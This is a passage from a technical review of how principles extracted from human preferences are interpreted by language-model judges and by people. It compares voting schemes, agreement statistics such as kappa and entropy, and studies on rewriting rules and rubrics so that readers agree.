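| Arbitrary preferences | The lead over majority vote disappears | The lead remains |
| Majority vote, with the model's unaided choice deciding ties | Most of the gap closes | Most of the gap remains |
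| User's question added to the voting prompt | The gap hardly changes | The gap may shrink |

The arbitrary preferences would separate the two explanations best. Reversed labels might only bring out the "opposite persona" that Findeis and colleagues suspected. For the test to be fair, the preferences would have to conflict within a single pair of answers, for example when one answer praises cats and the colour blue and the other praises dogs and green. Clifford and colleagues found that the gap narrowed when they refined the principles, which is compatible with either explanation.

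### Why a small decision tree cannot count votes

A decision tree appeals to anyone who wants to check a verdict, because each case follows a single path of questions to an answer. Clifford and colleagues prove that this form is badly suited to counting. For an odd number $d$ of principles that all vote for A or B, a tree that always gives the majority verdict needs at least

$$2^{(d-1)/2}$$

leaves, which are the endpoints where the tree gives its answer. For 31 principles, one more than in their constitutions, the minimum is 32,768.

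The tree can't safely answer "A" until it has checked at least $(d+1)/2$ votes for A, because all the unchecked votes might be for B. At most $(d-1)/2$ votes are then unchecked, so each leaf that answers "A" covers at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ of the possible combinations of votes. A wins in half of all combinations, which is $2^{d-1}$, so the tree needs at least $2^{d-1}/2^{(d-1)/2} = 2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves that answer "A".

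The actual number is much larger. A tree that checks the votes one at a time and stops as soon as either side has 16 needs about 601 million leaves for 31 principles. Checking the votes in a different order would not reduce this number, because a majority vote treats all principles alike.

A decision tree needs only $2d+1$ leaves to represent priority voting over $d$ principles, or 61 leaves for 30 principles, because it can go down the ranking and stop at the first principle that applies. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to learn something like a priority rule. In Clifford and colleagues' results, the decision tree agreed with priority vote on 83.6% of pairs and with majority vote on 74.7%. Boosted trees can come closer to counting because they add up many small trees, and they did about as well as majority vote.

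However, the lemma concerns exact majorities over every possible combination of votes, and real cases are simpler. On average, only about five of the 30 principles applied to a pair, so a modest tree might still have come close to majority vote. The decision tree's low training accuracy suggests that this one didn't, though its principles had been picked to suit majority vote.

Another option would be a weighted vote with learned weights, which a person could read as a list of principles with a number beside each. Clifford and colleagues did not include one, but Findeis and colleagues describe two systems that work similarly. One adds up hand-written statements about an answer to help train chatbots, and the other predicts people's preferences from qualities such as friendliness.

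### Drawing one principle at random

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues did not combine principles within a single comparison. For each pair of answers, they drew one of 16 harmlessness principles at random and asked a model which answer was better by that principle. They then used the model's probabilities for the two answers to train a second model to score answers. They made about 183,000 comparisons, or roughly 11,000 for each principle. Their qualitative impression was that varying the principle made the scoring model noticeably more robust than using the same one throughout.

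In the jumper case, drawing one principle at random would favour A two times out of three. Each comparison uses only one principle, so nobody has to rank accuracy against layout. But over thousands of similar comparisons, about two thirds of the labels would favour answers like A, and the scoring model would learn to rate them higher. The random draw gives each principle roughly equal weight, even though nobody decided that they matter equally.

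*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) used the same random draw with principles about what benefits humanity. It also suggested that averaging over all the principles for each comparison might produce better data, but left this for future work because it would take more computation. Averaging would make the equal weights explicit and show how much the principles disagreed on each pair.

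## What happens when people apply the principles

Nearly all the interpreters so far have been models, although the point of a constitution is that people can read it and object to it. Researchers could give people and models the same principles and cases, and count how often their votes match. Frequent matches would suggest that people and models read the principles alike. Researchers could also show a principle to one group of people but not to another, and have both groups predict judgments they haven't seen. Better predictions from the group that saw the principle would show that it contains information about the judgments that people can use.

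People and models can apply a principle in the same way even if it does little to help people predict the judgments, and a principle can help with prediction even if people and models apply it differently. They would probably cast much the same votes under "select the more polite response", but people could guess many of the judgments without it. If the judges had an odd preference for answers that end with a question, a principle stating this could improve people's predictions a great deal, even if a model that also counted rhetorical questions voted differently from people on a fifth of the cases.

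### Experts and models grading the same research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a research goal from each of a set of published papers, along with a list of requirements that a good plan should meet. One requirement, for example, was that a proposed system must run without manual work. They then trained a language model to write research plans and asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with those of the untrained version on 100 goals, with three experts voting on each goal. GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet voted on the same pairs of plans.

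The majority of the models picked the same plan as the majority of the experts 69.2% of the time (± 9.4). Some of those matches would have happened by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Experts and models agreed in 69% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.30. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so these figures imply a chance level of about 56%. That is higher than 50% because the trained model's plans usually won. Two judges who each chose the trained model's plan 68% of the time without reading any plans would agree in $0.68^2+0.32^2\approx 56\%$ of comparisons. The observed agreement was 13 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 44, and 13/44 is about 0.30.

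The correction matters even more for the separate criteria on which the experts and models compared the plans. The table gives each model's agreement with the expert majority, with kappa in brackets.

| Criterion | Experts preferred the trained model's plan | GPT-5-Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% | 83.6% (0.33) | 83.8% (0.26) | 78.0% (−0.09) |
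| Soundness | 72.5% | 80.5% (0.32) | 77.3% (0.03) | 69.6% (0.05) |
| Better predicted outcomes | 73.4% | 78.6% (0.41) | 75.6% (0.01) | 55.4% (−0.05) |
| Feasibility | 36.4% | 70.9% (0.23) | 62.8% (0.16) | 73.3% (0.20) |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% | 65.8% (0.33) | 50.0% (0.09) | 64.1% (0.22) |

Goel and colleagues note that agreement is generally higher on objective criteria, such as whether a plan addresses the requirements, than on subjective ones, such as whether it is clear. This holds for the percentages, but GPT-5's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is the same for both. The trained model's plan won so often on requirements that GPT-5 would have matched the experts about 76% of the time by chance, compared with about 49% on clarity. Claude matched the experts on requirements in 78% of cases but still did slightly worse than chance. The results are therefore weak evidence that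 models and people agree more closely on how to read objective criteria than subjective ones.

The experts and models also graded each requirement separately as met or not met, which is closer to applying a single principle. The model majority matched the expert majority on only 45% of the requirements for the trained model's plans. The models agreed with 97% of the experts' "not met" grades but only 35% of their "met" grades. It follows that the experts passed about 84% of the requirements and the models about 30%.

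Goel and colleagues think that experts and models treated partly met requirements differently. The experts generally passed a requirement if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The models were told to fail it if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven guidelines, for example by overlooking a flaw or costing more than necessary. Much of the models' strictness may therefore come from these instructions rather than from how they read the requirement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a similar gap without those guidelines. On six of seven sets of answers, essays and dialogues graded on a scale, all three language models gave lower grades on average than the human raters. There too, the raters and models had different instructions, and the raters may have followed unwritten grading conventions.

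If the only difference is that models are stricter, changing the cut-off might remove most of the disagreement. Principles that compare two answers mostly avoid this problem because they need a cut-off only to decide whether they apply.

### Insurance clauses

Law offers a cleaner comparison because American judges often give weight to a word's "ordinary meaning", or how ordinary people would read it. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in a hearing that the most useful way to find it would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. In a case about a contractor's insurance for "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots what the word meant, reasoning that they had learned from an enormous range of ordinary writing.

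In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested this idea against a survey similar to Roberts's poll. An earlier study led by Brandon Waldon had given more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and its "accessories", and an accident breaks the GPS device in the car. About 30 people judged each of the 138 scenarios, answering that the policy covered the loss, that it did not, or that they couldn't decide. Purushothama and colleagues gave the same clauses and scenarios to 15 models, but added their own question about how ordinary speakers would understand the key word.

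GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation between scenarios in how many people said the loss was covered. It matched the majority's verdict in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered", so it removed a little over half of that baseline's errors. The 83% is somewhat generous, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between GPT-4's "yes" and "no". The next best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, matched the majority in 79% of scenarios, and most of the smaller models did little better than always answering "covered".

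GPT-4 and the people disagreed about Belinda, a sculptor whose insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". She fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her floor and walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4 was almost certain that it did. The question given to GPT-4 drew attention to the phrase "internal source", and a bathtub inside a house seems to be one. People may have focused on "water" instead, and paint isn't water. If so, the two sides could agree on what each phrase means but disagree about which one decides the case.

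The wording of the question also strongly affected the answers. Purushothama and colleagues asked it in nine ways. One version replaced "yes or no" with "no or yes", and another asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the loss was not covered. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all nine times in only five of the 138 scenarios. Some of these versions are hard for people too, but the human study used only one format, so we don't know how often people would have contradicted themselves.

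Purushothama and colleagues conclude that the match is too weak for courts to rely on. This may not hold for current models, because every model they tested is at least a generation or two old and the larger ones did better. Their design is still a good template for studying principles. Researchers could replace the insurance clauses with extracted principles and the losses with pairs of chatbot answers, then ask 30 people and several models to vote.

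### How far people agree with one another

When two people vote differently, a model cannot agree with both. If 83% of people say that Belinda isn't covered, no single verdict can agree with more than 83% of them. A model can still agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it departs from the common reading less often than individuals do, so the agreement between two people isn't the highest score a model could reach.

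Suppose each person follows the common reading of a principle in 80% of cases, independently of everyone else.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person and another | 68% |
| One person and the majority of three others | 74% |
| A model that always follows the common reading, and one person | 80% |
| The same model and the majority of three people | 90% |

The gap between the model's 90% and the people's 68% overstates the model's advantage over a person. Part of the gap is real, because the model departs from the common reading less often than a person does. The rest comes from comparing the model with a majority, which is easier to agree with than an individual.

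*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing models with the average of several people's scores, instead of with one person's, can change the conclusion. The study used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people and by five models (GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B). On whether an answer did what the question asked, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.474, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between a model and one person was lower, at 0.418, but the correlation between the models and the average of the three people was higher, at 0.519.

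The rise follows from the averaging alone. If $r_{MP}$ is the correlation between a model and one person, and $r_{PP}$ is the correlation between two people, then the model's correlation with the average of $k$ people is

$$r_{MP}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r_{PP}}}=0.418\sqrt{\frac{3}{1+2\times 0.474}}=0.519$$

Mukherjee and colleagues report this figure. For a fair comparison, they set one person aside and measured how closely that person and each model matched the average of the other two people. The person was closer to that average than a typical model, but the best of the five models was slightly closer than the person.

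The highest correlation a model can reach with one person's scores depends on how much people's scores have in common. If each score is a shared reading plus independent noise, $r_{PP}$, the correlation between two people, is the share of the variation that comes from the shared reading. A model that captured the shared reading perfectly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{r_{PP}}$ with one person, or 0.69 here, so a model can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that on four of the six graded datasets with several raters, the automated judges agreed with the averaged human grades more closely than an individual rater did with the average of the others.

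Low agreement between people also makes the majority vote a poor standard for judging models. The three experts in the research-plan study were unanimous on 33 of the 100 goals. They would have been unanimous on about 37 if each had picked the trained model's plan at random 70% of the time, whatever the goal. Their votes therefore show no clear agreement about the goals on which the other plan was better, though some experts may have rated the two plans equally, which would lower the count. With such votes, a kappa of 0.30 between models and the expert majority is probably close to the best any model could do.

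A majority vote is more reliable when more people vote. If 60% of a population favours one reading, a majority of three people chosen at random will favour the other 35% of the time. With 30 people, this happens about 10% of the time, and they tie another 8% of the time. The insurance study's 30 answers per scenario are therefore much better evidence of a shared human reading than three expert votes, even though the experts spent far longer on each case.

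### What models share with one another

When several models from different companies vote the same way on a principle, their agreement may be little better evidence than one model's vote that any competent reader would understand the principle that way. The models learned from much the same text, and their developers trained them in similar ways, so they may share a reading that people don't.

For example, every model on a panel might interpret "more concise" as "shorter", while people take it to mean "with less padding". The models would agree almost perfectly, and the difference would show up only when people voted on a long answer without padding and a short one full of it. Clifford and colleagues' 72.2% vote agreement comes entirely from models, so it doesn't show how people would have voted.

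Mukherjee and colleagues measured the difference by comparing three kinds of agreement on the same answers. The last column below is calculated from their figures, as explained after the table.

| Criterion | Two models | Two people | One model and one person | Shared readings of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the language acceptable? | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Does the answer contain made-up content? | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
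| Does the answer do the task? | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

On the first two criteria, which the paper classes as subjective, models agreed with one another about as much as people did. If models and people had applied the same reading with similar amounts of noise, a model and a person would also have agreed that much, at about 0.36. Instead, agreement between a model and a person was only 58% and 66% of agreement between two people. On the task criterion, whose answers a reader can check, it was 88%.

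One can separate the noise from the difference in reading with a standard correction from psychology. As before, it treats each score as the group's shared reading plus independent noise. With $r_{MM}$ as the correlation between two models, the correlation between what the models share and what the people share is

$$\frac{r_{MP}}{\sqrt{r_{MM}\,r_{PP}}}$$

A correlation of 1 would mean that people and models read the criterion alike and differ only by noise. For acceptable language it is 0.58, so the models' shared reading accounts for only about a third ($0.58^2$) of the variation in the people's shared reading. Averaging the scores of 100 models would help little, because it would remove each model's noise but not the difference between the two shared readings. Mukherjee and colleagues found that combining models moved the scores towards the models' shared reading, not towards the people's.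 Training models on human ratings widened the range of scores they used but hardly changed which answers they favoured.

The gap may be smaller in English, since models have had less text to learn from in languages such as Odia and Malayalam. The human scores could also reflect local knowledge that isn't part of the criterion. In a second set of health questions in three Indian languages, models chose the better of two answers, as interpreters do in the preference studies. Kappa was 0.445 between two models and 0.128 between a model and people. That dataset combines its human ratings into one reference, so it gives no figure for agreement between people.

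Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares three language models with Jev, a cheaper model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. Where Jev was most confident and differed from the human label, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. A second or third model is therefore a poor check on the first. Some of these errors could be sound readings of the written criterion, because the human raters had other instructions, but the models still interpreted it similarly to one another and differently from the raters.

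Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, argue that models often agree because they reward the same surface features, such as confident tone and tidy formatting. In their example, models scored a pitch to investors for an education start-up in China that promised rapid growth from after-school tutoring. Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9, although China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When the models had to write down relevant knowledge and their own likely biases before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

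When Song and colleagues tested the answers of two models this way, the average correlation between the judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 for the other. They take this as evidence that the earlier agreement was shallow, but the judges also wrote their own scoring criteria under the new procedure, and judges with different criteria will agree less. When each judge wrote its criteria with no common structure, the correlation was about 0.24. Giving the judges the same headings, with no further content, restored 62% of the total agreement.

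Song and colleagues have scores only from models, so they can't show that people would have read the criteria differently, and many people outside China would also have missed the tutoring ban. Their evidence does show that models can agree closely on a score while missing a fact that should decide it. It also suggests that a few shared headings can produce much of the agreement, so agreement is a poor measure of how much the full wording conveys. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) found that clarifying rubrics raised consensus among models only. Using models' votes to remove an ambiguity may therefore not help people, since the votes don't show which reading the human annotators had in mind.

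### Helping people predict judgments

In the second test, people read a principle and try to predict what other people decided. The standard is those decisions, not a model's vote, so a principle can do well even if the people predicting read it differently from every model.

In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu and colleagues tested whether hypotheses written by models help people make judgments. Participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine, or whether a person or an AI had written a text. Seeing the hypotheses made them 7.4 points more accurate on the reviews and 14.2 points more accurate on the AI-written texts. Model-written hypotheses can therefore help both people and other models. But people have a lot of room to improve at spotting fake reviews, and the labels were again facts, not preferences or moral views.

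None of the earlier studies of moral verdicts or chatbot preferences tested whether a new group of people could use the extracted principles to predict further judgments.

The test would be harder to interpret with moral judgments. Readers have moral views, so the group without principles could score well by giving their own opinions, much as a model does when it already shares the judges' taste. The test would be most informative with judges whose views differ from the readers', such as members of another profession or culture. The researchers would have to ask readers what the judges decided, not what the readers think is right, because a reader can understand a principle without agreeing with it.

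A third group should get an unrelated principle, as in the control tests for models. Readers should see the principles without the cases that produced them, or they might learn the judges' habits from the examples instead of the wording. Any gain would then have to come from what the principle conveys to someone who doesn't know how a model interpreted it.

The experiment would not need to be large. Suppose people without a principle were right 60% of the time and people with one 67%, a gain close to Liu and colleagues' smaller result. Researchers would need about 740 independent predictions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or 37 people per group judging 20 cases each. They would need more people in practice, because one person's answers resemble each other and many people would judge the same cases. Three groups, each with three times as many people, would total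 about 330 participants, a quarter of the number in the insurance study.

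## Rewriting principles so that readers agree

When two models vote differently under a principle such as "provides more detailed actionable steps", the obvious remedy is to rewrite the principle. The rewrite can aim to match the human choices that the principle should reproduce, or to reduce disagreement between its readers. Researchers have tried both, and each approach mostly improved only the measure it targeted.

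### Rewriting to match people's choices

Clifford and colleagues also ran a modified procedure, ICAI+, which differs from the plain one only in how it generates candidate principles. The extractor proposes candidates as before, and the interpreter uses each one to vote on up to 100 training pairs. In most runs, the procedure drops a candidate if it applies to fewer than 2% of roughly the first 50 pairs, or if its accuracy is below 55% once it has applied to more than four. It keeps a candidate unchanged if its accuracy is at least 65%. If the accuracy is in between, the extractor sees some pairs that the principle got right and some that it got wrong, then writes a new version, which goes through the same tests. This continues until there are 50 principles, and the greedy search picks 30 of them.

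Clifford and colleagues prompt the extractor to rewrite the principle by adding conditions and exceptions, or choosing more precise words, so that the principle gets the failed pairs right without getting the others wrong. They don't ask for a text that other models will read the same way.

They also don't publish any principle next to its own revision, but their lists for AlpacaEval allow a rough comparison. The plain procedure produced the principle about "more detailed actionable steps". ICAI+ produced one that favours "actionable steps for implementing instructions", "unless the prompt explicitly requests general concepts or product recommendations". In the case of the tenant who asked whether two weeks without heating was legal, readers of the first principle had to decide whether "detailed" means many steps or full ones. The ICAI+ principle avoids that dispute by leaving out "detailed",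 but its readers have to decide whether "Is that legal?" is a request for general concepts.

Six of the first ten ICAI+ principles listed have an exception or condition, and in at least two of those six it depends on what the user asked for. The study's published voting prompt contains the two answers but not the user's question, so the interpreter has to guess from the answers whether the exception or condition holds.

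| Average over 18 combinations of dataset and model | Plain | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Held-out accuracy, model given the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Agreement between those two verdicts | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Two models agree on whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Two models favour the same answer | 72.2% | 73.0% |

Majority vote became more accurate in 16 of the 18 combinations, and both exceptions used GPT-5.4-nano. The rewriting seems to help beyond the effect of the filtering. When Clifford and colleagues built ten-principle constitutions from rewritten candidates only, majority vote did better than with candidates that had merely passed the filter.

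Majority vote and the model given the whole list probably converge partly because there are more votes to count. ICAI+ principles applied to about half of the held-out pairs on average, compared with a sixth for the plain principles. A typical pair thus gets votes from roughly 15 of the 30 principles instead of five, which makes ties rarer even if the wording is no clearer.

Agreement between different models on which answer a principle favours rose by 0.8 points on average, well within the two-point margin of error. GPT-4o-mini agreed with DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o about four to five points more often than before, but GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the same three models slightly less often. This would be expected if the rewriting suits a particular model. The model that writes the principles also determines, by its own votes, which pairs count as failures, and it revises a principle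 until those votes are right. Another model may interpret the revised text differently.

Agreement on applicability fell from 82.8% to 80.9% with ICAI+. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the new principles are less ambiguous but more complex, and they trace most of the drop to GPT-5.4-nano. The two percentages are not directly comparable, however, because chance agreement is 50% for principles that apply to half of the pairs and just over 70% for those that apply to a sixth. If the sampled principles are typical, ICAI+ produces broader principles, so its 80.9% is a better result than the earlier 82.8%.

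### Disagreement as entropy

He, Nadeem and colleagues aim at the disagreement itself. They imagine a set of reasonable readers of a rule. A way of reading counts as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical justification, and reasons without contradicting itself. For a set of rules $C$ and a case $s$, let $P(y)$ be the share of these readers who reach the verdict $y$. The disagreement is the entropy of their verdicts:

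$$D_C(s)=-\sum_{y}P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

If three of five readers say that an answer complies and two say that it doesn't, the disagreement is

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6+0.4\log_2 0.4)\approx 0.44+0.53=0.97\ \text{bits}$$

The measure rises steeply at first. With twelve readers, one dissenter gives 0.41 bits and four give 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. The measure is zero whenever all the readers agree, even if they are all wrong.

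The two ways to lower the entropy are to restrict the readers to a particular method of reading and to change the rule.

### Telling the readers how to read

For the first approach, He and colleagues took twelve methods from *Reading Law*, Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner's handbook on interpreting legal texts. The methods include the narrow and broad readings described earlier, the canon against supplying what the text leaves out, and the canon that naming one thing implies excluding others. Five open models judged 5,000 conversations under each of the five rules they had disagreed on most, once without any instruction on how to read the rule and once with each of the twelve methods. For every rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction.

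Reducing the set of permitted readings can increase disagreement, although He et al. reason that it cannot. Suppose eleven of twelve readings lead to "yes" and one leads to "no". Disagreement is 0.41 bits if all twelve are kept, but 1 bit if only one reading from each side is kept. Some of the methods in their experiment did increase disagreement.

Different methods helped with different rules. Most of them reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", only one method showed a net improvement on the measure He and colleagues used to compare them. They took the average fall in entropy in conversations where the models had disagreed and subtracted the average rise in conversations where the models had agreed. This weights the two groups equally, although the models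 had disagreed about this rule in more than 85% of conversations. If a method lowered entropy by 0.1 in 85% of conversations and raised it by 0.3 in the other 15%, it would score −0.2, even though average entropy across all conversations would fall by 0.04. The other methods may therefore have done better on this rule than the comparison suggests.

Instructions to read a rule narrowly or broadly also reversed many of the verdicts that the models gave without them. Whoever picks the instruction is therefore partly deciding what the rule requires, and producing agreement is a strange reason to decide that one way or another.

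### Rewriting the rule for twelve readings

For the second approach, He and colleagues simulated the reasonable readers with a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each case under all twelve methods. They chose the five rules with the highest entropy across those methods and had a smaller Qwen model rewrite them in two ways.

In one version, the smaller model saw three conversations that had divided the readers and wrote ten revisions. The procedure kept the revision with the lowest average entropy on a set of contested conversations, and repeated these steps until a round lowered the average by less than 0.01 bits. In the other version, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward weighted 80% toward low entropy and 20% toward staying close to the original, measured by characters changed. The best revisions follow, with their average entropy on 5,000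 new conversations.

| Original: the response must… | Entropy | Revised: the response must… | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression, religion and so on | 0.317 | not contain anything that violates it | 0.051 |
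| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

The drop is large, but three of the five revisions turn a duty into a prohibition, and readers agree because the revised rules require less. As with the rule about equality, readers can differ over whether an answer about a spreadsheet formula breaks the original rule on torture. They will all say that it satisfies the revised rule, because it doesn't promote torture. (He and colleagues describe this change the other way round in their discussion, but their published rules and scores show the change described here.)

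The other two revisions might produce agreement because almost every answer fails them. An answer about a spreadsheet doesn't prioritize reducing global risks, so a reader could reasonably fail it every time. Entropy would be close to zero whether almost all answers passed or almost all failed, so one also needs the share that pass to know whether a revised rule still distinguishes between answers.

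Seven people compared each revision with its original and judged whether the meaning had changed substantially. One training setup, in which the model practised on all five rules in turn, produced revisions that passed for every rule. The untrained model's revisions failed. It had turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers would find that rule very easy to apply, and the entropy measure does not penalize it.

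The seven people compared the texts of the rules but did not use them to judge conversations. Most accepted the revised torture rule, although its verdicts on a great many ordinary answers differ from those of the original read literally. He et al. acknowledge that their procedure improves consistency but does not guarantee that the new rule matches its author's intent.

It's also unclear how far the agreement extends beyond Qwen2.5, because the refinement experiment measured only one model's consistency across instructions. A model can be consistent in this way even when different models disagree severely. On the rule about universal equality, Qwen2.5 had given almost the same verdicts under all twelve methods, while the panel of five models was almost never unanimous.

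### Clarifying the clauses that judges dispute

Han and Kim ran a test closer to what a developer would do, using five current models as judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They started from existing grading instructions for news summaries (the SummEval dataset), medical conversations (HealthBench) and casual dialogue replies (USR). An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, split the SummEval and USR instructions into clauses, and HealthBench's 34 official criteria served as clauses unchanged. The judges then marked each clause as met, not met or not applicable on a sample of items.

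The procedure ranked the clauses by how often two judges disagreed about them. The editor rewrote the most disputed ones, up to half of the clauses for each quality being graded and at most five. The editor saw the disputed items and the judges' reasons, but no human grades. Where the sample allowed, the procedure also attached examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

Almost any edit might help a little, so Han and Kim included a control. Following the same instructions, the same editor rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen clauses that the procedure had not selected. It rewrote a total of 23 clauses in each version. The table shows the changes from rewriting the disputed clauses, with 95% intervals. Agreement among judges is measured with Krippendorff's alpha. The measure of agreement with people differs between datasets, so the figures in the last column can't be compared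 with one another.

| Dataset | Judges' agreement, against the original | Judges' agreement, against the control | Agreement with people, against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

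Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Only the two SummEval gains met that standard. The interval for the drop in agreement with physicians on HealthBench excludes zero, but not after a correction for nine comparisons.

The SummEval result is good evidence that disagreement between judges shows where a text is unclear, since rewriting other clauses did almost nothing for agreement. It is also evidence that resolving the disagreement doesn't bring the judges' grades closer to people's. Suppose a clause says that a summary should cover the important points, and the judges split over a summary that covers them but adds some trivia. The editor adds that a summary must leave out minor details, and now all five judges fail it. If human experts had passed that summary, the judges now agree on the wrong reading. An editor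 without human grades can't know which reading the experts had in mind.

Agreement with people was slightly lower with the rewritten disputed clauses than with the control on all three datasets. Every interval for the difference includes zero, though barely on SummEval, so this is weak evidence at most.

The editor was a Claude model, like three of the five judges, which might have made its wording easier for them. However, on SummEval, agreement rose at least as much among Haiku, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini Flash-Lite, which come from three different companies, as it did among the Claude models. When Han and Kim repeated the SummEval grading, the two non-Claude judges changed their scores less often with the rewritten clauses than with the originals, but Opus and Sonnet changed theirs more often.

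The null results on the other datasets are less informative. The editor rewrote only five of HealthBench's 34 criteria, and these affected 15% of the evaluation items. On USR, the judges already agreed well about several of the qualities.

The preliminary checks found one kind of error that rewriting might fix without any risk to the meaning. A HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it does *not* ask follow-up questions, yet two judges passed an answer that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku correctly explained that the answer should fail, but then gave the verdict "met". The criterion's negative wording caused the error, and stating it positively would probably help. Extracted principles that favour an answer because it "avoids" something may have the same weakness.

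Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and a small number of human labels to decide what those clauses should say. Principle extraction starts from human choices, so it already has those labels. ICAI+ uses the choices but consults only one model about each principle. An editor could use both disagreement and human labels by keeping only revisions that raise accuracy for every model on a panel, but none of these studies did that.

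### Choosing principles with a panel

A panel could also do its work earlier, when the procedure decides which principles to keep. The nearest example comes from grading rubrics. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate how consistently competent graders can apply each criterion, and discard the ones that fall short. If all the judges agree on $n_{\text{agree}}$ of the $n_{\text{total}}$ items they graded under a criterion, its estimated score is

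$$\hat q=\frac{1+n_{\text{agree}}}{2+n_{\text{total}}}$$

A criterion with unanimous verdicts on eight of ten items scores 9/12, or 0.75, and survives if the threshold is lower than that. An earlier method had required unanimity on every item, which is much harsher than it sounds. If each of $K$ judges independently errs with probability $\varepsilon$, a perfectly clear criterion survives $M$ items with probability

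$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)^K+\varepsilon^K\right]^M$$

With three judges, an error rate of 5% and ten items, a good criterion has about a 21% chance of passing the strict rule. The rule would reject about four out of five good criteria because of ordinary mistakes by the judges.

On one benchmark, JudgmentBench, discarding the inconsistent criteria raised agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. Han and Kim's editor instead kept the disputed clauses and rewrote them. The two results are hard to compare, because some of the rise on JudgmentBench may come from the judges and the people having easier questions to answer. Discarding criteria also has a drawback that kappa doesn't measure. Readers will agree about whether an answer uses a numbered list and disagree about whether it is respectful, so a filter like this tends to keep criteria about lists and drop criteria about respect.

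Chen and colleagues also measure how well a criterion separates the systems under test, to guard against rules that everyone reads alike because everything passes them. Their measure is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that a system meets the criterion. $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 when half of the systems pass, about 0.05 when 95% pass, and zero when all do. By this measure, the revised rule on torture would probably score very low on ordinary conversations.

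The same idea would be simple to apply to extracted principles. The ICAI ranking scores a principle by one model's right votes minus its wrong votes, and a panel version would average that score over several models. If one model's habits typically shift a principle's measured accuracy by four points, and the habits of six models are independent, averaging over the six reduces the shift to about $4/\sqrt{6}\approx 1.6$ points. Averaging would not remove the effect of habits that the models share. Clifford and colleagues needed about 10,000 calls for the votes in each plain ICAI run, or roughly $7 at their average price. Six models would cost about $40, so it is a little surprising that no one has published a test.

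### Attaching decided cases

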